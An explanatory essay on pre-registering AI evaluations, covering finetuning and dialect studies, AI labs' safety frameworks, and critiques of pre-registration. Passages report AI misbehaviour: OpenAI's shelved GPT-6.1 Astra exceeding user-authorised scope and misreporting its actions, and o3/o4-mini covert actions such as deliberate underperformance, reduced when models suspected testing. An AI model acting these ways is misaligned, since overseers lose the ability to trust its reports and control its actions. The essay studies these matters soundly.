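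The researchers chose a stricter reading after seeing the results, which would normally be suspicious, but here it worked against their own findings. The missing lists can't have changed a score, and the researchers can still use the saved requests to check what they sent. The rule is mostly at fault, because it made a late hash as serious as a new scoring method.

The first three studies had deviations too, but none of them demoted a whole study. In the first, Xu and Chen waived a stopping rule once so that a run could continue. In the second, they had to move to another graphics card when their cloud account ran out of money. They repeated 900 calls per model on the new card, as the plan required, and got identical output. In the third, they relaxed some automatic checks that had been halting the searches, and they say nobody can know which harnesses the searches would have produced under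 the original checks.

### Training on the wrong errors

When a program written by a language model fails a test, the user can show the model the failed program and the error, or ask again. Many researchers have reported that showing the error helps. In *Form, Not Content?*, Mehmet İşcan asked whether the information in the error is responsible, or whether a longer, more structured prompt would help as much regardless of its content. He tested this first with prompts and then with finetuning.

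For the finetuning experiment, İşcan trained two adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code-writing model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The first adapter learned from 1,964 examples that each paired a task and a failed program with the error the program had produced. The second, a placebo, learned from the same tasks and errors, but with the errors shuffled so that no task kept its own.

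Suppose one program fails because it reads past the end of a list, and another because it adds a number to a piece of text. In the placebo data, the first program is paired with the second one's error message. The placebo adapter is trained on the same number of examples as the real one, with the same layout and mix of errors, but it can't learn which error belongs to which program. If both adapters improve the model equally, the gain must come from something they share, such as practice with the format.

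The training recipe was the same for both:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Compressed to 4 bits per weight, and not trained |
| Adapter size | Rank 16, with a scale of 32 and dropout of 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 |
| Training | 2 passes through the data, in 491 steps |
| Maximum example length | 1,024 tokens |
| Source of examples | 236 tasks, none of them used for testing |

İşcan's written procedure takes a fixed recipe as input and includes training as a later step, which suggests that he settled the recipe before he trained the adapters.

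He then tested the base model and both adapters on 40 programming tasks that the base model found hard. Each model had four attempts per task. The first two were blind, and if both failed, the model was shown its previous attempt and the real errors for each of the last two. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests. To succeed, the real adapter had to solve at least four more tasks than the base model and at least four more than the placebo. He had a second, hidden set of tests to use if it succeeded.

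The base model solved 8 tasks, the adapter trained on real errors solved 8, and the placebo solved 10. The study missed both targets, and the registered verdict was "train-null". Because the adapter had failed on the public tests, İşcan never ran the hidden ones.

He also ruled out two less interesting explanations: that the software had never loaded the adapter, and that training had damaged the model. With the same random seed, the adapter changed the model's output, and switching it off restored the original output exactly. To check for damage, he had allowed the finetuned model to fall at most two blind tasks behind the base model on a set of 12 control tasks. It solved 4, and the base model solved 3.

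The result is weaker evidence than the verdict implies, because the real adapter and the base model differed on only eight tasks, and each solved four that the other didn't. With eight such tasks, an adapter with a 75% chance of winning each one would still miss the target of a four-task lead about a third of the time, and an adapter with no effect would meet it about 14% of the time. The placebo and the real adapter differed on only four tasks, of which the placebo solved three, so there is no reason to think that wrong errors are better than right ones. İşcan had committed beforehand to describing a miss as a failure to confirm the effect, never as a refutation, and he does so.

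### The same placebo in a prompt

In the prompt experiment, the model received the error information directly, from a controller that learned during the run which errors mattered. There were three comparisons:

| What the model received | Tasks solved, of 40 | Lead the controller needed | Lead it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors from the learning controller | 10 | | |
| The same layout with the error information emptied out | 12 | 5 | −2 |
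| Errors taken from a different task | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Real errors from the same controller with learning switched off | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The plan also included a falsifier, a result that would count against the idea itself. If the controller did no better than the emptied-out prompt, its gain could not be credited to the error information. The controller solved two fewer tasks than the emptied-out prompt, so the falsifier applied.

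İşcan discloses that the emptied-out placebo prompt was originally much too weak. It left out the programming task as well as the errors, so the model could not have solved anything. He noticed this during the pilot, put the task back and recorded the amendment. With the original placebo, the same controller would very probably have passed this comparison.

An earlier stage of the project had a similar reversal. A method for dividing attempts between sampling settings seemed to gain 6.0 percentage points. When İşcan gave every method the same number of attempts, the gain disappeared. He withdrew the claim but kept the old record, with a link to the corrected one.

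### Replies in the user's variety of English

Zhizhuo Kou and colleagues, in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied how training affects a chatbot's willingness to answer people in their own kind of English. They wrote each of 287 requests in Standard American English and again in several other varieties, including African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and British spelling. They then compared the replies. Their main measure is

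convergence = (difference between the replies) ÷ (difference between the requests)

where each difference is in the density of features typical of the variety. At 1, the replies differ as much as the requests do. At 0, the model answers everyone alike. The measure ignores words that the model copied from the request.

The researchers first examined ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They registered their predictions before the main runs but after the developers had trained the models. Replies became more standard as training went on. In OLMo-2-7B, convergence to British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.058 after preference training, in which a model learns which of two replies to prefer.

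Kou and colleagues predicted that preference training would widen the gap in convergence between well-regarded forms, such as British spelling, and stigmatized ones, such as African American English. The gap did not widen, and in OLMo-2-7B it shrank from 0.093 to 0.030 because there was less convergence overall after training.

Their main finding is that preference training favoured matching some varieties of English over others, even though the models' replies did not show this pattern. They compared two replies with the same content, one of which matched the user's variety, and measured how much preference training had raised the probability of each. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families.

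The researchers chose this test after registering a different one. The registered analysis found an effect in the same direction in nine of the ten families, but its interval excluded zero in only two. They also ran the separate analyses for each family after seeing the data from 32-billion-parameter models, and in one of those models the unadjusted effect was in the opposite direction. There are good arguments for the later test, which compares replies to the same request, but its result is exploratory. The body of the paper discloses all of this, but the abstract reports only the result of ten out of ten.

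The third prediction was that convergence would rise gradually as researchers added more preference pairs in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish. To test this, they repeated the preference training of OLMo-2-1B with such pairs added. Convergence did not rise with 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 added pairs. They then tried 60,000, which was not in the plan. Convergence rose in all four training runs, by 0.023 to 0.090, but the models also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

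### Five targets for a new training method

To correct this, Kou and colleagues designed a method called calibrated accommodation pairs. It turns a standard reply into two dialect versions, one with about as much dialect as the user's request and one with dialect in every sentence. The training pairs teach the model to prefer the matching version over both the standard reply and the exaggerated one for a dialect speaker, and to prefer the standard reply over the exaggerated one for someone who writes Standard English.

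The researchers froze five targets before they had any results. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a team setting targets for its own finetuned model early and then missing most of them. The control in the table is a model trained on the same number of added pairs, all in Standard English. "One-sided pairs" are the kind used in the earlier experiment.

| Target for OLMo-2-1B | Result | Outcome |
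|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features not used in training at least 0.02 above the control | 0.173 above | met |
| Amount of dialect closer to the user's than with one-sided pairs, and none added for Standard English users | Singlish at 0.79 of the user's level (one-sided: 2.59), African American English at 0.17 (one-sided: 0.18) | missed |
| Replies follow changes in how much dialect the user writes | A slope of 0.19, where 1 would be a full response | missed |
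| Following instructions no more than 2 points worse than the control | 2.1 points better | met |
| Standard English when the user asks for it | 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, against 0.00 for the control | missed |

The missed targets matter to users. A person who writes in Singlish and asks for an answer in Standard English will still get some Singlish back. Replies to people who write in African American English still contain far less of it than their own writing does, so the method is not yet calibrated for one of the two varieties used in training. The method added no detectable dialect to replies for people who wrote in Standard English, whereas the one-sided pairs did.

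A pilot had already suggested that the method would produce too little dialect. The researchers continued without adjusting the method, as they had said beforehand they would. They later tried a version that aimed for more dialect and labelled it exploratory. This version roughly doubled the gain in convergence, to 0.340, but also put more dialect into replies to people who had asked for Standard English.

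The method also missed its first target on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Convergence rose by 0.017 (interval 0.009 to 0.026), short of the required 0.02. The gain is probably real, but the interval includes 0.02, so it is unclear whether the true gain is below the target. The one-sided pairs gained 0.154 on the same model.

The paper also reports that the new method's gain on OLMo-2-1B was 4.0 times that of the registered one-sided pairs, 0.173 against 0.043. But the one-sided pairs came from an older version of the software that writes the pairs. When the researchers rebuilt them with the new version, the gain was 0.201, slightly more than the new method's. The advantage of the new method is therefore that it makes the model less prone to overusing dialect. With the rebuilt one-sided pairs, replies in Singlish contained about ten times as much dialect as the user had written.

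### What an ordinary write-up would probably have left out

Each of these projects had an accurate result that would have made a good abstract by itself. A harness search raised a model's score by 34 points. A learning controller solved 10 tasks, compared with 7 for the same controller without learning. A new training method produced four times the gain of the old one.

Comparisons with a constant answer, a placebo and a rebuilt baseline each undercut one of the findings. None of these comparisons requires pre-registration, and two of the three were not pre-registered. A team that wants to avoid fooling itself may benefit more from an afternoon of testing against constant answers and shuffled training data than from a long plan.

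The registered plans mattered more for the unwelcome results. Without a registered target, the finding that a model doesn't fully obey a request for Standard English could have gone unreported. İşcan would have had little reason to publish a finetuned model that tied with the model it was finetuned from. Readers of Kou and colleagues could not have known that a result of ten out of ten was two out of ten under the analysis the researchers first chose.

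## Do the large AI laboratories commit to evaluation criteria in advance?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and state what the company will do if a model acquires them. A framework resembles a pre-registration because the company writes it before the model exists. But it usually describes the danger in words, and the company decides later which tests to run and how to interpret the scores.

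The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company keeps old versions online and has published some of its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and governments have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish such frameworks.

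### What a framework fixes

| | Pre-registered evaluation | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the model exists | Measure, threshold and decision rule | The dangerous ability, usually in words, and the safeguards it calls for |
| Questions and prompts | Frozen, then published or at least hashed | Chosen by the company and mostly unpublished |
| Verdict | Follows from the registered rule | The company's judgement of all the evidence |
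| Changes | Logged as deviations from the original plan | A new version replaces the old one |
| Consequence of a bad result | The team reports a missed target | The company may add safeguards, or delay or cancel the model |

Each version of Anthropic's policy is public and has an effective date, so outsiders can easily check that it came before a given model. They can't check whether the tests for that model were also set in advance. Companies have a good reason to keep the questions secret, since detailed questions about weapons could help someone build one, but they could still publish a hash of the sealed question file.

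The team in the medical coding example wanted a high score, whereas a company testing for dangerous abilities benefits from a low one. A poor prompt or a tight token limit can lower the score, so a safety evaluation needs a rule for how hard the testers must try to bring out the model's best performance. Researchers call this effort "elicitation".

### Four lapses in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept to the first version of its policy. It listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements:

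| Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations 3 days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring | It removed the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | It began to track such gaps systematically |
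| The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further scaling | It noted in the new policy that its methods could not predict such buffers confidently |

The three-day delay probably matters least. The missing techniques included best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers count the best one, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Leaving them out can make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

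In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic says that the missing techniques would probably have led to "slightly better model performance" and that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The review is somewhat like a deviation log, but it doesn't name the models or give scores with and without the missing techniques, so readers have to trust that judgement.

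Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. After missing a deadline, it extended the deadline for later rounds only. This looks bad, but the company did it openly and argued that rushed testing produces worse elicitation.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause. In the 2024 version, the company had promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision to drop it reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

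Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. The first is that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

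The second reason is that governments had been slow to act. The third is that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

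The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

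Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads this as the company "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying instead on arguments it finds reasonable. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly complains that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about the risk.

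The critics are right that the new policy binds the company less. Ambiguity alone doesn't justify dropping the promise, though Anthropic's complaint about it is credible. A team with an ambiguous threshold can define it more precisely, or decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic had done the second by adding the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. The other two reasons, about competitors and governments, explain the change better.

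Anthropic can still choose to delay a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, after raising the safety and security standards it requires before training starts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least argue that a given finding obliged the company to stop, but they now depend much more on its willingness to stop.

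The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Version 3.1 reworded the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.3 revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show most of these changes, but readers still need to check which version applied when the company tested a particular model.

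### Is 1.97 less than 2?

A criterion without a decision rule is hard to apply, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0 then set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The two can differ a great deal, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI abilities improving twice as fast.

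In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though one still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

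The medical coding team would treat this result as undecided, and its plan would state in advance who bears the burden of proof. The result does not establish whether the speed-up is above or below 2, so the conclusion depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it is below 2 or someone has to show that it is above 2. A threshold of "twice as fast" does not specify which of these applies. Because the threshold is meant to warn of a danger, the burden should fall on Anthropic, as it does on a team with a no-worse-than target.

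Three verdicts followed within a week in November:

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator | The company has met the threshold |

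The first verdict comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the other two. Anthropic explained that the verdict in its filing rested on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Declaring a threshold met before any model clearly crosses it is also the cautious choice. But no outsider could have reached the verdict by applying a published rule to published results.

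Outside reviews are useful only to the extent that the company lets the reviewers publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, but left them free to share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that they changed none of their conclusions. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

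### Pass marks in recent system cards

A system card is a company's report on a new model and its safety tests. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic assesses Claude Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model meets the lower threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could not do this. The summary doesn't state what score would have put the model over the higher threshold, so readers can't tell how close it came.

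Numerical pass marks also become less informative as models improve. A commentary on the company's Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Every recent model would reach a pass mark on such a test. The commentary also mentions that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

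The clearest target stated in advance concerns Anthropic's safeguards rather than a model. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the goal's original wording, its deadline of 1 January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal on 6 October.

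This goal has several parts of a good target: a date, a baseline, a forecast and a planned method of assessment. Its threshold is weak. Anthropic would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the participants, and it could weigh many minor weaknesses against a few serious ones in several ways. It also compared its system with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, after it had set the goal. With a registered scoring rule, an outsider could have reached the same verdict from the same list of weaknesses.

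### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI said that it had registered forecasts of GPT-4's abilities, but a forecast doesn't commit a company to withholding a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what the user had authorised or for telling the user what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

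These accounts identify the failing areas and the direction of the change, but not the tests, the scores or the passing threshold. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* refers to "deployment thresholds", which suggests numbers, but gives none. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had written down a threshold before testing or its staff decided after seeing the results that they were not good enough.

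The decision still matters, because cancelling a planned release on the eve of a developer conference is expensive, and OpenAI did not let the gain in persistence make up for the loss in obedience. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the two as a trade-off, because a model that is less inclined to give up may also be more inclined to carry on without permission. A company that expects such a trade-off can register an improvement target for one and a no-worse-than target for the other. Registering these targets would also help outsiders interpret the releases that go ahead, since they cannot currently tell whether those models met the same standard. OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable, so outsiders will face the same question if it releases the result.

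### Held-out tests of anti-scheming training

Laboratories sometimes keep safety tests out of training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models less likely to scheme, or secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of principles against scheming before acting, and measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

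The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. As with Tülu 3, the researchers held out whole evaluations instead of part of each one.

The paper's abstract reports the reduction but no target rate, so readers can compare 0.4% only with the baseline. To set a target, the researchers would have had to decide what rate is low enough, which depends on how people use the model. At 0.4%, a million tasks like the ones tested would still produce about 4,000 covert actions, though ordinary use should produce fewer because the researchers designed these tasks to provoke them.

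Holding out the evaluations also can't stop a model from recognising them as tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. When the researchers raised this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they lowered it, the models took more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the reduction came from the models noticing the test.

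## What does the practice fail to protect against, and what is said against it?

Freezing an evaluation stops a team from adjusting it to suit the results. It doesn't fix an evaluation that was already faulty, and readers learn nothing from a plan that the team never publishes.

### Bugs and wrong measures

When a team freezes its materials, it also freezes any mistakes in them. Suppose 30 of the 800 answers in the medical coding team's key are out of date, and the finetuned model learned the same outdated codes from its training data. The team could follow its plan exactly and still overstate the gain by up to 3.75 points. A second run would repeat the error, as Xu and Chen found with some of the faults they planted.

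The best protection is to look for faults before the materials are frozen and to allow openly reported repairs afterwards. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026) cites the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who argues that some deviations from a plan make a study's conclusions more valid, for example when the plan contains a mistake. The coding team should correct the 30 answers and publish both the original and corrected scores. If the correction changes the verdict, the measuring instrument has failed and the target remains untested.

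Freezing an evaluation does not protect against a wrong measure, which is harder to notice because everything works as intended. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built three new test sets for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. They drew all three from the same pool of candidates and removed any wrong labels they found. The sets differed in how often people had matched the photographs to their labels, although the average rate was above 70% in each. A team could have frozen any of the three in good faith, but the average accuracy of existing models was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one set, 3.2 points lower for another and 2.1 points higher for the third.

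A team can reduce this risk by registering several reasonable versions of the test, along with a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro suggests, for example, reporting the worst result. The coding team could require a gain both on questions from patient records and on questions from a professional exam. Neither set would help if the hard part of the job is finding the diagnosis in a forty-page record, so the team should also ask a medical coder to read the plan.

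### Plans too vague to bind

Maziarz quotes a definition of an ideal plan as one that describes every step, allows only one reading of each, and rules out any other steps. Real plans fall well short of this. He cites a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their pre-registrations, which found that the plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. In another group of 27 studies, only one reported all its deviations.

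In a well-known simulation, five common choices left open to researchers could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

Some gaps are hard to avoid because people can't register a decision they don't know they are making. Observers of a pre-registered clinical trial in the Netherlands saw the investigators make some choices without considering any alternative. Evaluators of language models make many such choices by leaving the software's default settings in place. Khurdi's models, for example, ran with a token limit that did not match the one in the logs.

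Maziarz cites a comparison of economics field experiments with and without an analysis plan, which concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result).

A team can test its plan for vagueness in about an hour. It gives the plan and a file of invented answers to a colleague who hasn't seen the scoring script, and asks whether each target was met. If the colleague's results differ from the script's, the plan can probably be read in more than one way. This test could have exposed the ambiguous "pooled" rate in Khurdi's plan.

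### Targets the team already knows it will reach

Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux wrote much of *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours pre-registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates has two ideas: that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of rational thought. After looking at the soldiers, he sees that only the second idea fits and registers only that one. Readers will think he made one prediction and got it right.

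A finetuning team can do the same with its development scores. Suppose its finished model leads the baseline by 10 points on 400 development questions that nobody used for tuning. The team then registers a target of "at least 5 points" on 800 held-out questions, judged by the point estimate alone. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, the team has about a 97% chance of meeting the target. A success would still confirm that the gain carries over to new questions, but the prediction would be less bold than it appears.

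Vaccaro's template helps by having researchers answer questions about their pilot, although they could lie. A finetuning team can go further by printing the pilot result beside each target and listing everything it measured in the pilot but left out of the plan.

### The registrations nobody sees

Maziarz points out that if twenty teams each register an honest test of a treatment that does nothing, on average one of them will get a false positive at the usual 5% level. If only that team publishes, readers will see a successful pre-registered study and have no reason to doubt it. Researchers can also report selectively within a study. He cites research in which the reports of about half of pre-registered psychology experiments left out at least one registered hypothesis.

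Automated research could make selective publication much worse because an AI agent can write a plan as easily as it can run a test. Lu used an agent to test ideas for compressing language models and published the failures, but a company could run many more such tests and publish only its successes.

Suppose its agents register and test 1,000 training tricks, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a trick that works:

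| Tricks that really work | True successes | False successes | False share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 40 | about 48 | 54% |

The false share depends on the quality of the ideas rather than the number of tests. But if testing takes almost no effort, poor ideas become worth testing. This moves a project from the first row towards the second, even though every published success would still have a genuine, accurately dated plan.

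A project can remedy this by numbering its registrations in a public registry and stating in each paper how many it has made, how many it has finished and how many met their targets. A reader who knows that 88 of 1,000 tests succeeded can see that many of the successes are probably false. Vaccaro draws a parallel with meta-analyses, which combine existing studies and are also easy to rerun until the answer looks right. Medical researchers now widely endorse registering meta-analyses.

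### Does the gaming only move to an earlier stage?

Maziarz argues that even a perfect plan would not solve the problem of unreliable findings. Journals reward results that differ from what others have published, and results often depend on small choices that are all defensible. He cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-scan experiment. Researchers who know their field can guess which design will give the result they want and register that one, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

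In his medical examples, a sponsor can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. It can also compare the drug with a sugar pill. A placebo that imitates the drug's side effects would produce a stronger response in the control group and make the drug look less effective.

Pre-registration does not stop a finetuning team from choosing targets it already expects to meet. After a few projects, the team knows which benchmarks finetuning tends to improve and which baselines are easy to beat, and it can put both in its plan.

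However, readers who see a weak baseline in a public plan can object to it, possibly before any results exist. Maziarz accepts that pre-registration makes individual results more credible and p-hacking harder. He is mainly concerned with fields where many teams study the same question and compete for novelty, whereas a company describing its own model wants a high score. He gives evidence for both of his premises but does not measure how often researchers pre-hack.

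His suggested alternatives include looking for effects large enough to survive any reasonable design, and analysing the data in many reasonable ways at once (multiverse analysis). A team can write either into a plan. A gain of 10 points that holds up across two question sets and ten prompts is more convincing than a gain of 5 points on one question set with one prompt, whether or not the team registered the analysis.

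### The cost to exploratory work

Socart worries most that pre-registration will discourage curiosity. He points to a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, an early language model, which found that the model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, even across different scripts, and that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed these findings beforehand. Zeny replies that exploratory studies don't have to register. But even without a requirement, if reviewers come to trust registered work more, supervisors may steer their students towards safe confirmatory studies.

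Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. A single setting where a technique works is enough to show that it can help, but showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. If the coding model misses its target, the team has therefore learned about that model and its recipe, but cannot conclude that finetuning never improves medical coding. That narrower finding is enough to assess a claim about a released model.

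Several of Søgaard and colleagues' other objections concern bureaucracy, such as the extra work for reviewers and the risk that a team will register an idea to claim it and then never do the study. They assume that reviewers assess every plan, because van Miltenburg and colleagues had argued for registered reports. A team that uploads a dated file needs nobody's approval, so it avoids most of the delay of review, but it also loses early criticism that might have caught a badly chosen measure.

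Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring pre-registration only for confirmatory research where society can tolerate little risk of error, such as medical or legal decision support, though researchers could still relabel a registered study as exploratory. For other research, they think fast and open replication will correct most mistakes. This is reasonable if a developer publishes the weights, questions and code, but outsiders can't repeat an evaluation if the developer keeps them private. Søgaard and colleagues also say that very large language models should perhaps require registration, because few people can afford to repeat their pretraining.

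### Public test sets worked anyway

A stronger objection to these precautions is that machine learning made real progress even though researchers put their test sets on the internet and repeatedly checked their models against them. Moritz Hardt makes this case in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that benchmarks rank models reliably, even though the individual scores are not reliable.

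Recht and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new images. The ImageNet results come from the hardest of the three new sets, which matched the original most closely.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
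| Fall in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Accuracy of the original leader, old and new | 98.4% and 95.5% | 82.9% and 72.2% |
| Its rank on the new test | 1st | 3rd |
| Points gained on the new test for each point gained on the old | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Scores fell sharply on the new images, but the order of the models barely changed. The more accurate models tended to lose less. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the fall, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results. The researchers think the new images were slightly harder, but they could not rule out that reuse of the old images had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

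*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence that participants in over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle had overfitted to the public test. It compared the public rankings with the final rankings, which used test data that participants had not been able to check against.

One explanation, from earlier work by Hardt and Avrim Blum, is that developers learn little about the quirks of the test set if they respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far. Another is that successful models tend to resemble one another, so choosing between them benefits less from luck than the number of attempts suggests.

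In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of training settings and picked the best twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The ranking of model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of adjacent types swapped places. They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set, provided they say so.

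### One finetuned model on a small test set

A finetuning team usually wants to claim that one model beats its baseline by a certain number of points, not to rank thirty models trained on the same data. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee that number.

The ImageNet replication illustrates this. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found this approximate relationship between old and new accuracy, in percent:

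new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Two models that scored 93% and 95% on the old test would score about 84.5% and 87.9% on the new one. Their order stays the same, but the gain grows from 2 points to 3.4. It would miss a target of "at least 3 points" on the old test and meet it on the new one. The team could not have known that the old test understated the gain.

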